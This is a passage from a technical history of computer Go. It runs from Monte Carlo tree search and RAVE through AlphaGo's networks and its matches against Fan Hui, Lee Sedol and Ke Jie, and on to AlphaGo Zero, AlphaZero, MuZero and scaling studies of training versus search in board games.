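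The tree search also corrects its estimate of the move with one refutation. It chooses White's replies by the same rule, so once it has found the winning reply, it visits that reply more and more often. Black's average for the move then falls from 98% towards zero. A plain average therefore approaches the minimax value as the number of visits grows.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move approaches zero as the number of visits increases, but this does not make the full game searchable. In their tests on artificial game trees with b moves per position and a depth of d, UCT needed roughly b^(d/2) visits to find the right move reliably, about the same as alpha-beta pruning. UCT's practical advantages were that it could give a reasonable answer when stopped early and that it needed no evaluation function.

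Crazy Stone won a 9 × 9 tournament on KGS in 2006, although Coulom thought luck had played a large part in the six-round event. In longer matches against GNU Go, it won 25% of games with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen. It was better at evaluating the whole board, but it lost games because of long tactical sequences such as ladders. Coulom doubted that searching the whole board in one tree would be reasonable on 19 × 19.

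### MoGo and shared statistics

MoGo, a program by a French team, showed that one tree could work on the full board. One of its main additions was rapid action value estimation, or RAVE, which builds on Brügmann's way of averaging. A point that is valuable now is often still valuable ten moves later. RAVE therefore gives a move credit for every playout in which the same player occupied that point later on, as well as those that started with it. The program combines the two averages:

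value = (1 − β) × move's own average + β × shared average,

where β falls from 1 towards 0 as the move gets more visits of its own. Suppose a move has won 4 of its own 10 visits, but playouts in which it appeared at any stage have won 120 out of 200. With β = 0.8, its value is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56.

The shared average can be badly wrong in a fight, where one nearby stone may make a move vital or useless. But overall it helped MoGo so much that the best value of c was zero. MoGo also used small patterns to make its playouts more sensible and statistics from expert games to give new moves a starting value.

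### Results against professionals

On a 9 × 9 board, the program MoGo beat the professional Guo Juan in a fast game in 2007, and Fuego beat Zhou Junxun, a top professional, in 2009. On the full board, programs still needed handicaps. The following wins come from *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* and the British Go Association's history.

| Year | Program | Professional | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
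| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori | 8 and 7 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun | 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | 5 and 4 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida | 4 |
| 2013 | Zen | a top professional | 3 |

The list contains only wins, and the British Go Association is unsure how seriously the professionals took these exhibition games. But ratings on KGS show the same trend. Zen reached 6 dan there in 2012, at 15 seconds per move. John Tromp, a player of about 1 dan who later computed the number of legal positions, beat Many Faces of Go in a $1,000 challenge match in 2010 but lost a rematch against Zen in 2012.

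Progress slowed after 2013. The German champion Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, won matches without a handicap against Crazy Stone in 2014 and Zen in 2015, though he lost the first game of each. Zen still received three handicap stones when it beat the professional Kobayashi Koichi in March 2016.

One reason was that playouts misjudge positions that depend on one exact sequence. Suppose White can capture a black group only by finding five particular moves in a row, and a playout has a one in ten chance of choosing each. Only one playout in 100,000 shows the capture, so the group looks safe. The search can correct this if its tree reaches the end of the sequence, but the first four moves look useless until the fifth appears, so the search rarely tries them. If the board has several such fights, the search has to work through all of them in the same tree.

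*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* warns that improving the moves in the playouts can weaken the program as a whole. This can happen when the rules for choosing moves make the same mistake in every playout, because averaging the playouts cannot remove the mistake.

### Networks that predicted expert moves

By 2014, most recent progress had come from better knowledge of which moves to search, drawn mainly from patterns in expert games. The best pattern-based systems predicted up to about 41% of strong players' moves but played poorly without search.

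In December 2014 two groups showed that deep convolutional networks could do much better. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained eight-layer networks on two collections of more than 80,000 games each. Training one network took about four days on a single graphics processor. The networks predicted 41.1% of the moves in professional games and 44.4% in games between strong players on KGS.

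*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a twelve-layer network that was trained on 27.4 million positions from KGS and predicted 55% of moves. Aja Huang, a co-author and 6-dan amateur, predicted 52% on a small sample from the same data. Both groups had built early policy networks, which give every move a probability. They also tested them as raw networks, playing the most probable move without search.

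| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues, 3 layers, small | 37.5% | 3% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 3 layers, larger | 48.0% | 62% |
| Clark and Storkey, 8 layers, KGS games | 44.4% | 86% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 12 layers | 55.2% | 97% |

Networks that predicted expert moves more accurately did not always play better. Clark and Storkey's network beat GNU Go more often than a more accurate one by Maddison and colleagues. One likely reason is that Maddison and colleagues' networks received the most recent moves as input. Experts often reply close to the last move, so this information makes prediction easier. Removing it from an earlier network reduced accuracy from 34.6% to 21.8%. Clark and Storkey left it out because they wanted their network to base its predictions on the position itself.

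Clark and Storkey estimated their networks' strength at 4 to 5 kyu. Maddison and colleagues' largest network played about as well as the tree search program Pachi with 10,000 playouts per move, but won only 11% of games when Pachi had 100,000. Clark and Storkey noted that a network trained on expert games has seen few of the positions that arise after bad moves, and might play poorly in them. The programs in these tests did not deliberately look for such positions.

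The networks were especially promising for guiding search. The expert's move was among the twelve-layer network's ten most probable moves 94% of the time. A search limited to the ten most probable moves at each turn would examine 10,000 lines at a depth of four moves, instead of 1.6 billion.

But the network could evaluate only about 850 positions per second, while the tree search ran about 47,000 playouts per second. Maddison and colleagues therefore let the search continue while the network evaluated positions, and added the network's move probabilities to the tree when they were ready. With 100,000 playouts per move, the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. AlphaGo later used a policy network in the search's rule for selecting moves.

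### What experts expected

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that Go would be harder to program than chess, because its principles were "more qualitative and mysterious". By the early 2000s, according to Maddison and colleagues, many researchers had concluded that a program could not learn to evaluate Go positions well.

The success of tree search made experts more optimistic, but few gave dates. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014) gave Monte Carlo tree search "a chance at cracking Go". In a May 2014 interview with Wired, Coulom guessed that a program might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. Clark and Storkey expected that combining a network with tree search could surpass existing programs. In October 2015, the same month Zen lost to Dickhut, AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui, the European champion, five games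 to none.

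## AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017

DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, developed AlphaGo. The program combined the Monte Carlo tree search of earlier Go programs with neural networks that suggest moves and evaluate positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described it in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, published in Nature in January 2016, a few days after Tromp announced the exact number of legal positions.

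### Predicting expert moves

DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 KGS games by players of 6 to 9 dan. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The network has 13 convolutional layers. Its input describes each point with 48 features, such as the colour of any stone there, how many turns ago a player placed it and how many liberties its group has. Two of the features come from a small search that checks whether a move would capture or save stones in a ladder, so the network didn't have to learn to read ladders.

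The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of expert moves in games outside the training data. It processed each position in all eight rotations and reflections and averaged the outputs, which took 55 milliseconds. The version that played Fan Hui took 4.8 milliseconds and predicted 55.4%, about the same as Maddison and colleagues' 2014 network. The slower version won 69% of games against the faster one when neither used search, but only 5% when each guided AlphaGo's search, because slower predictions left time for less searching.

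A few milliseconds per move is too slow for playing thousands of games to the end, so DeepMind also trained a rollout policy (a rollout is another name for a playout). This simple formula adds up weights for small patterns of stones around the candidate move and the previous move. It chooses a move in 2 microseconds. The Nature paper gives its accuracy as 24.2%, but AlphaGo's co-developer Aja Huang said in a June 2016 talk that the correct figure was 30%, according to notes in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (2016).

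### Learning to win

DeepMind then copied the policy network and trained the copy to win games. In one day it played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, chosen at random so that it would not adapt too closely to its latest version. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the weights ρ for every move the network had made:

change in ρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to its move a in position s, and z is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. Every move in a won game becomes more likely, including the bad ones. Over many games, good moves appear in wins more often than bad moves, so their probabilities rise overall.

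The new network won more than 80% of its games against the original. It used no search and won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move. Maddison and colleagues' network had won 11% against Pachi at the same setting.

Yet AlphaGo played better when the original, weaker network guided its search. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players choose among a variety of promising moves, while the stronger network, trained to win, concentrates on a single best move. A search benefits from several good candidates. DeepMind could still use the stronger network to produce games for training an evaluation.

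### The value network and its training data

The value network has nearly the same structure as the policy network, but it outputs one number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). An output of 0 means an even chance of winning, and 0.4 means a 70% chance.

DeepMind first tried to train the value network on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same final result, so the 30 million KGS positions contain only 160,000 separate results, or about one for every 180 positions. The network could therefore reduce its training error by memorising games. For instance, an unusual arrangement of stones in one corner can identify a game, and so its winner, though it may have nothing to do with why that player won. The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between prediction and result, was 0.19 on the training positions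 and 0.37 on new ones, a gap known as overfitting.

To fix this, DeepMind generated 30 million new games and took one position from each. Memorising a game no longer helped with any other position in the training set, so the network had to rely on patterns that many games share. The error rose to 0.226 on the training positions but fell to 0.234 on new ones.

For each game, the program picked a random turn between 1 and 450. The policy network trained on human games chose the moves before that turn, the program then made one random legal move, and the stronger network played both sides to the end. Only the position just after the random move went into the training set. The random move and the varied play before it made the positions more diverse, but most of the stones still came from a network that imitated people. The set contained about one in every 7 × 10^162 legal positions.

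A single output of the value network was nearly as accurate as the average result of 100 rollouts played by the stronger policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

### Choosing which move to search

At each position in the tree, AlphaGo selects the move with the highest value of

average value + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

P is the move's prior probability from the policy network, and n and N count visits to the move and the position, as in UCT. The constant c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. The bonus still shrinks as the move is visited more, but it is also proportional to P.

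In the previous section's UCT example, three moves had winning rates of 60%, 55% and 40% after 150 visits. On AlphaGo's scale, these rates become averages of 0.20, 0.10 and −0.20. Suppose the policy network gives the moves the probabilities below and spreads the remaining 18% thinly over the rest of the board.

| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.303 | 0.503 |
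| B | 0.30 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.448 | 0.548 |
| C | 0.02 | 10 | −0.20 | 0.111 | −0.089 |

B gets the next visit. If its average stays at 0.10, it gets five visits in a row before A overtakes it. UCT chose C here, but under AlphaGo's rule, C's low prior keeps its bonus small. If the policy network had given C a probability of 0.20, its bonus would have been 1.11 and C would have had the highest score by far.

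When a visit reaches the edge of the stored tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and the rollout policy plays one game to the end, with a result z of +1 or −1. The program combines them as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz,

with λ = 0.5. If the value network gives 0.4 but the rollout ends in a loss, V is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3. One rollout is a very noisy measurement, but the search averages over many visits. Like earlier programs, AlphaGo then plays the move with the most visits, because a few extreme evaluations affect that choice less than they affect the averages.

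### Narrowing and shortening the tree

Silver and colleagues put the number of legal moves in Go at about 250 per turn and the length of a game at about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10^360 lines of play. AlphaGo's policy network narrows the search by directing it to a few moves at each turn. Its value network shortens the search by evaluating positions long before the game ends.

Either reduction would be far too small by itself. A program that considers only five moves per turn but follows every line for 150 moves would still face 5^150 lines, or about 10^105. If it considers all 250 moves but stops after ten turns, it faces about 10^24. With both limits, there are 5^10 lines, or just under ten million. AlphaGo has no fixed limits and searches some lines much more deeply than others, but the two reductions multiply in the same way.

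AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, compared with about 60,000 for AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues argue that AlphaGo made up for this by selecting positions more intelligently and evaluating them more precisely. Each position took much more computation, so AlphaGo still needed a large computer.

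### What each part contributed

DeepMind tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. Each had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The versions without the policy network set the priors with a simpler policy based on small patterns.

| Version | Elo | Games won by the complete version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 | |
| Without the value network | 2,416 | 95% |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 | 99% |
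| Without the policy network | 2,077 | 100% |
| Value network only | 1,655 | 100% |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 | 100% |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 | 100% |

In the same tournament, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929, Zen 1,888 and Pachi 1,298. AlphaGo was therefore stronger than every older program even with any one of its three parts removed. Removing the policy network lowered its rating the most.

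AlphaGo lost more strength without rollouts than without its new value network. Silver and colleagues see the two evaluations as complementary. The value network approximates the results of games between strong players, which would take too long to play out during a search. A rollout gives an exact score, but for a game between weak players. The two evaluations make different errors, so averaging them cancels some of the error.

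More hardware helped up to a point. With two seconds per move, AlphaGo's rating rose from 2,181 with one GPU to 2,738 with two and 2,890 with eight. A version spread over many machines reached 3,140 with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Increasing the hardware to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs added only 28 points.

### Other programs and Fan Hui

The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

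From 5 to 9 October 2015, the distributed version played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional. It won all five formal games, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. The two also played five informal games at a much faster pace, and Fan won two. Both sides had agreed in advance that Fan would choose the time limits and that only the formal games would count.

Fan was far from the top of the professional ranks, so the result left doubt about whether AlphaGo could beat stronger players. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, predicted that he would beat AlphaGo in a landslide.

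### The match with Lee Sedol

The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of $1 million. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods, as Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*.

DeepMind had improved the program since October, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, their paper on the later AlphaGo Zero. The networks were larger, and the value network learned from fast games that the whole program played, using its search, instead of games played by a policy network alone. DeepMind repeated that training several times. The Seoul version ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks. In DeepMind's tests, it was three to four handicap stones stronger than the version that beat Fan.

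| Game | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | Black | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | White | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | Black | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | White | AlphaGo | 280 |

All five games ended in resignation. After the second, Lee said he had never felt ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Some of AlphaGo's late moves in that game looked slack to commentators, but DeepMind had trained the networks on wins and losses, with no reward for a larger margin. AlphaGo would therefore select a move with a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over one with an 80% chance of winning by 20 points.

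### Move 37 of game 2

After Lee placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right edge, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to it on the fifth line. Players usually avoided this kind of move because it lets the opponent secure too much territory along the side. Several commentators thought it was a mistake, and Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win.

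DeepMind's engineers found that the policy network gave about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that this number comes from the network trained to imitate people. It therefore estimates how unusual the move was, not how good it was. A low prior reduces a move's bonus, so the search visits it later, but it does not lower the average value found on those visits. AlphaGo plays its most visited move, so the search must have found enough value in this one to outweigh the low prior.

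Later analysis by the Go program KataGo, in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), supports the choice, recommending the same point after one preliminary exchange of moves.

### Move 78 of game 4

In the fourth game, Lee first took territory around the edges while AlphaGo built a large area of influence in the centre. He had used this strategy since game 2 without success. With move 78, he wedged a white stone between black stones in the centre. AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a serious mistake.

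Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that the value network put AlphaGo's chances of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the error became apparent only at move 87, according to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commented on the match, called Lee's move brilliant on the day. After a careful review, he concluded that it didn't work, according to *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016). A correct reply would have kept AlphaGo ahead, but the move won because AlphaGo evaluated the resulting position incorrectly.

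### What the developers said about the mistake

According to a post in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Hassabis said in an interview that AlphaGo had given Lee's move a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. The poster suggests that the search had therefore spent little time on the move before Lee played it. AlphaGo reuses the part of its search tree that follows the opponent's actual move, so after an unexpected move it has little earlier analysis to use. The poster also had the impression that AlphaGo replied even faster than usual.

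The move's low prior probability can explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for it, but not the whole mistake. Once the stone was on the board, that probability no longer mattered, and AlphaGo searched from the new position. It still chose a bad reply and overestimated its chances for several more moves.

According to the notes in wineandgolover's thread, Huang offered two possible causes in his June 2016 talk. One was a horizon effect, in which the moves that reveal the problem are too deep in the tree for the search to find in time. The other was a weakness in the value network, which might have been trained on too few similar positions. Both can contribute at once, since a search needs to look further ahead when its evaluations are wrong.

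Huang said that the latest version answered move 78 correctly. The note-taker understood that DeepMind had mostly just continued training the program. More training improves both the evaluations and the choice of moves to search, so the fix doesn't show which explanation was right. It also doesn't show how many similar weaknesses remained, which someone in the audience asked Huang about.

Right after the game, lead researcher David Silver had said in a statement published by the Korean technology site beSUCCESS that AlphaGo learned from self-play, so it was "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". He added that a strong player might be able to push the program into one of these holes, and that internal tests alone were unlikely to find them all.

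According to the German broadcaster DW, Lee said that AlphaGo had more trouble playing Black and responded badly to unexpected moves. He nevertheless asked to play Black in the last game, because he thought a win with Black would be worth more. Redmond thought AlphaGo made a similar mistake in the middle of the board at move 48, but it recovered and won a close game.

### Master and Ke Jie

Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an anonymous player using the names Magister and Master won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. The player was a new version of AlphaGo. According to Silver and colleagues' paper on AlphaGo Zero, this version used the same training method as AlphaGo Zero and, like it, a single network for both policy and value. But it was first trained on human games, and it kept the hand-designed input features and rollouts.

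Master ran on a single machine with four TPUs, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. DeepMind rated Master at 4,858 Elo in an internal tournament, compared with 3,739 for the Lee version and 3,144 for the one that beat Fan. At a gap of 1,119 points, Master would be expected to win 99.8% of its games against the Lee version. Those ratings come from games between programs, so they don't measure exactly how far Master was ahead of human players.

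In May 2017, Master played three games in Wuzhen, China, against Ke Jie, then the highest-ranked player in the world. Ke lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo did not play to increase its lead, so the score is weak evidence that the game was close. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that Ke "pushed AlphaGo right to the limit" in the second game (quoted in 9to5Google, 2017). Ke resigned that game after 155 moves and the third after 209.

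DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition. In December 2017 it released a teaching tool with Master's estimates for 6,000 openings but never released AlphaGo itself, so outsiders could not test it for more positions like the one after move 78.

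## Learning from self-play alone, 2017 to 2021, and how much search it still needs

AlphaGo's networks first learned to imitate human players, and its search relied partly on rollouts. In October 2017, five months after the match with Ke Jie, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which used neither human games nor rollouts. The program started from random weights and learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind built in the rules, the grid layout of the board and the fact that a rotated or reflected position has the same value. It left out the hand-designed features for liberties and ladders, and even the usual ban on filling one's own eyes.

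### The self-play loop

A tree search guided by a network usually finds better moves than the network alone, because it examines what happens after each move. The network can therefore be trained to predict the move the search chooses. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better moves for the next round of training. DeepMind (2017) described the program as becoming its own teacher.

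Three processes run at the same time:

1. Self-play: the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 visits per move, which take about 0.4 seconds. For every position, the program stores the board, the search's preferences among the moves and the eventual winner.
2. Training: the newest network learns from batches of 2,048 positions, which the program picks at random from the latest 500,000 games.
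3. Testing: after every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

The search selects moves by nearly the same rule as AlphaGo's, but it evaluates each new position with the network alone.

If the program always played the move its search visited most, its games would be too similar to learn much from. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, it therefore chooses each move with a probability equal to that move's share of the visits, so a move with 400 of the 1,600 visits has a one in four chance. The program also replaces a quarter of each prior probability in the current position with random noise, so the search sometimes visits moves to which the network gives a very low probability, but can still reject them.

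An untrained network's evaluations of Go positions are useless, so the first useful information comes from the rules, which determine the winner of every finished game. Positions near the end are presumably the easiest to learn, and once the network evaluates them well, a search that reaches them can give better values for earlier positions. To save time, the program resigned games that looked lost. It played 10% of games to the end regardless, which let it set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games it could have won.

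### The loss function

Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, v is the network's evaluation of a position and z is the result of the game, both on AlphaGo's scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). If v is 0.2, the term is 0.8² = 0.64 when the player wins and 1.2² = 1.44 when the player loses. If players win 60% of games from positions the network does not distinguish, the average result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The average error is lowest when v equals that result, so the term pushes v towards it.

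The second term compares the probability p(a) that the network gives each move with the probability π(a) from the search. Suppose that early in a game the search divides its visits between three moves in the proportions 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, while the network gave them 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The term is then 0.95, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the network matched the search exactly.

The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by c = 0.0001. It penalizes large weights, which limits overfitting.

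AlphaGo's earlier self-play training made every move in a won game more likely, including the mistakes. AlphaGo Zero's training had a separate target for every move. A good move in a lost game became more likely if the search gave it more weight than the network did, so the network got much more precise feedback than one result per game would provide.

### One network with two outputs

AlphaGo Zero's network receives the positions of both players' stones over the last eight turns, plus the colour to play. It needs the earlier turns because the current stones don't show which recaptures the ko rule forbids.

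The larger of DeepMind's two versions has one convolutional layer followed by 39 residual blocks. Each block contains two convolutional layers and adds their output to its input. The layers therefore only have to learn a correction to what the network has already calculated, which makes very deep networks easier to train. After the last block, the network splits into two parts, or heads. The policy head gives a probability to each of the 361 points and to passing, and the value head gives the evaluation v.

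Silver and colleagues tested this design separately. They trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games and combined each with the same search. Replacing the plain convolutional layers of AlphaGo Lee (the version that beat Lee Sedol) with residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points. Using one network for both policy and value instead of two added about 600 more. One network takes less computation than two, but Silver and colleagues think it helps mainly because it has to learn features useful for both tasks. Since all four networks learned from the same games, the combined gain of about 1,200 points came from the network's design and would not have required training without human games.

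### Training and results

| | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, including the first layer | 20 | 40 |
| Weights (estimate) | 23 million | 46 million |
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| 100-game match | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against Master |

After three hours, the smaller version played like a human beginner and concentrated on capturing stones. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. During training, it rediscovered common human corner sequences and later replaced some of them with variations of its own.

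Ladders are among the first things a human player learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. A single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether a ladder works, and AlphaGo Zero had to learn this from its own games, without AlphaGo's built-in ladder search.

For comparison, DeepMind trained a network with the same design on human games from KGS. This network predicted 54.3% of professional moves, against 49.0% for the smaller AlphaGo Zero network. But the self-trained network better predicted who won those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. With search, AlphaGo Zero overtook the human-trained player within 24 hours of training. As in the 2014 experiments, predicting expert moves more accurately did not produce a stronger player.

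The match against Master doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because Master also used hand-designed features and rollouts. But it shows that a program can become stronger than Master without using any of the three.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, Science, December 2018) describes three main changes. AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. It doesn't rotate or reflect positions, which would be wrong for chess. And it always generates games with its latest network, without first testing whether it is stronger than the previous one.

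In Go, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours. After 13 days of training, it won 61% of games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, a lead of about 78 Elo points. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the result interesting because AlphaZero did not use Go's symmetries, which gave AlphaGo Zero eight times as much data from each game. AlphaZero had other advantages, however. Both programs trained on 700,000 batches, but AlphaZero's were twice as large. It also generated its games on 5,000 TPUs, while later programs such as KataGo needed far less computation.

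In chess and shogi, AlphaZero played the leading conventional engines, which used alpha-beta search.

| Game | Opponent | Positions per second, AlphaZero | Positions per second, opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 60,000 | 60 million | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Shogi | Elmo | 60,000 | 25 million | 91.2% of games won |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of the thinking time, searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions. With a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, it won 46% of their games.

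These figures are counts of positions, and AlphaZero needed far more computation to evaluate each position than a conventional engine did. On a Go board, one pass through a 20-block network takes about 8 billion multiplications. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and 44 processor cores, while its opponents ran on 44 cores and could not use TPUs. AlphaZero needed a much smaller search in each game, but the comparison doesn't show that it needed less computation.

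*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives a reason why Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks better than alpha-beta. A network's evaluations contain errors, and minimax tends to pick out the largest ones, while Monte Carlo tree search averages them. Suppose 50 replies are equally good and the network's errors have a typical size of 0.1. The highest evaluation will be about 0.22 too high, while the average of all 50 will be off by only about 0.014. This assumes the errors are independent. If the network makes the same error in all 50 positions, averaging doesn't reduce it.

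*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules inside the search with a network that predicts what the program needs to know about the position after each move. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the current position and the result of each finished game. It became slightly stronger at Go than AlphaZero.

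### How strong is the network without search?

DeepMind entered the raw network of the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, which needs only one evaluation per move, in a tournament against programs that had five seconds per move. The raw network was rated 3,055. The last column applies the Elo formula to the gap between the ratings.

| Opponent | Rating | Games the raw network should win |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 | 37% |
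| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 2% |
| Master | 4,858 | 1 in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 1 in 210,000 |

The last two predictions are too extreme to check by playing games, but the order is clear. The raw network was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 GPUs and could examine roughly 300,000 positions in five seconds. Learning had therefore replaced nearly all the search needed to play at that level.

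Yet adding search to the same network raised its rating by 2,130 points. In the tests of the original AlphaGo, the single-machine program had been 1,373 points stronger than its raw policy network. Better learning made the raw network much stronger without making search less valuable. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the hardware differed and AlphaGo's search also used rollouts. Some of the 2,130-point gain comes from the value head, which the raw player doesn't use.

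Dean writes of AlphaGo that pattern recognition alone does not lead to superhuman play. The same is true of AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which can be expected to lose 98% of its games against the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

MuZero trained with 800 visits per move, or about 0.1 seconds, but its strength at Go kept rising when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it 10 seconds. According to Fortune (2020), the improvement from 0.1 to 50 seconds was about the difference between a strong amateur and a strong professional. In Atari video games, however, MuZero played well with a single visit and stopped improving at around 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its predictions were less accurate in those games, so longer searches helped less.

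### Trading training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training can substitute for search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could measure how far his own programs were from perfect play.

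Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron (a unit that calculates one number) to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 versions from different stages of training and had them play one another. A tenfold increase in training computation raised the best achievable rating by about 500 points, until the networks approached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two games in three.

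That ratio also appears in a simple game. If one player draws two random numbers and the other draws one, the player with two has the highest number two times out of three. Jones notes that Hex may work similarly, with each player drawing a number of strategies proportional to its computation and the player with the better strategy winning, but he allows that the match may be a coincidence.

On the 9 × 9 board, Jones then varied the number of positions searched during play from 1 to 512. A player with ten times the training computation needed only about a fifteenth of the computation per move to keep the same rating. This trade-off ends when the search is down to a single position.

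Jones had expected that gaining strength through training would take much more compute than gaining it through search, because training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise, while a search has to find a good move in only one. But training happens only once, and every later move benefits from it.

Learning can therefore replace search completely at a fixed rating in 9 × 9 Hex. A player at the highest rating may still benefit from search unless its network already plays perfectly. Jones's best players matched MoHex on these small boards. In full-size Go, the raw network was rated more than 2,000 points below the same network with search, so search could still improve its play considerably.

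In the experiments, the training computation needed to match perfect play grew only sevenfold with each line added to the board. By comparison, going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 points and multiplies the number of ways to fill the board by 3^17, or about 129 million. "Perfect" here refers to results in games between programs, so a network could meet this standard and still misjudge positions that never came up.

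### Larger networks or more search

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, separated the effect of network size from that of training. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. All the agents used 300 visits per move. With enough training, an agent's chance of beating another depended on the ratio of their numbers of weights, N:

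expected score = 1/(1 + (N_opponent/N)^0.88).

In Pentago the exponent was 0.87, so an agent with twice as many weights as its opponent should score about 65%. One with ten times as many should score about 88%, a gap of roughly 350 Elo points. The rule held until the agents came close to perfect play.

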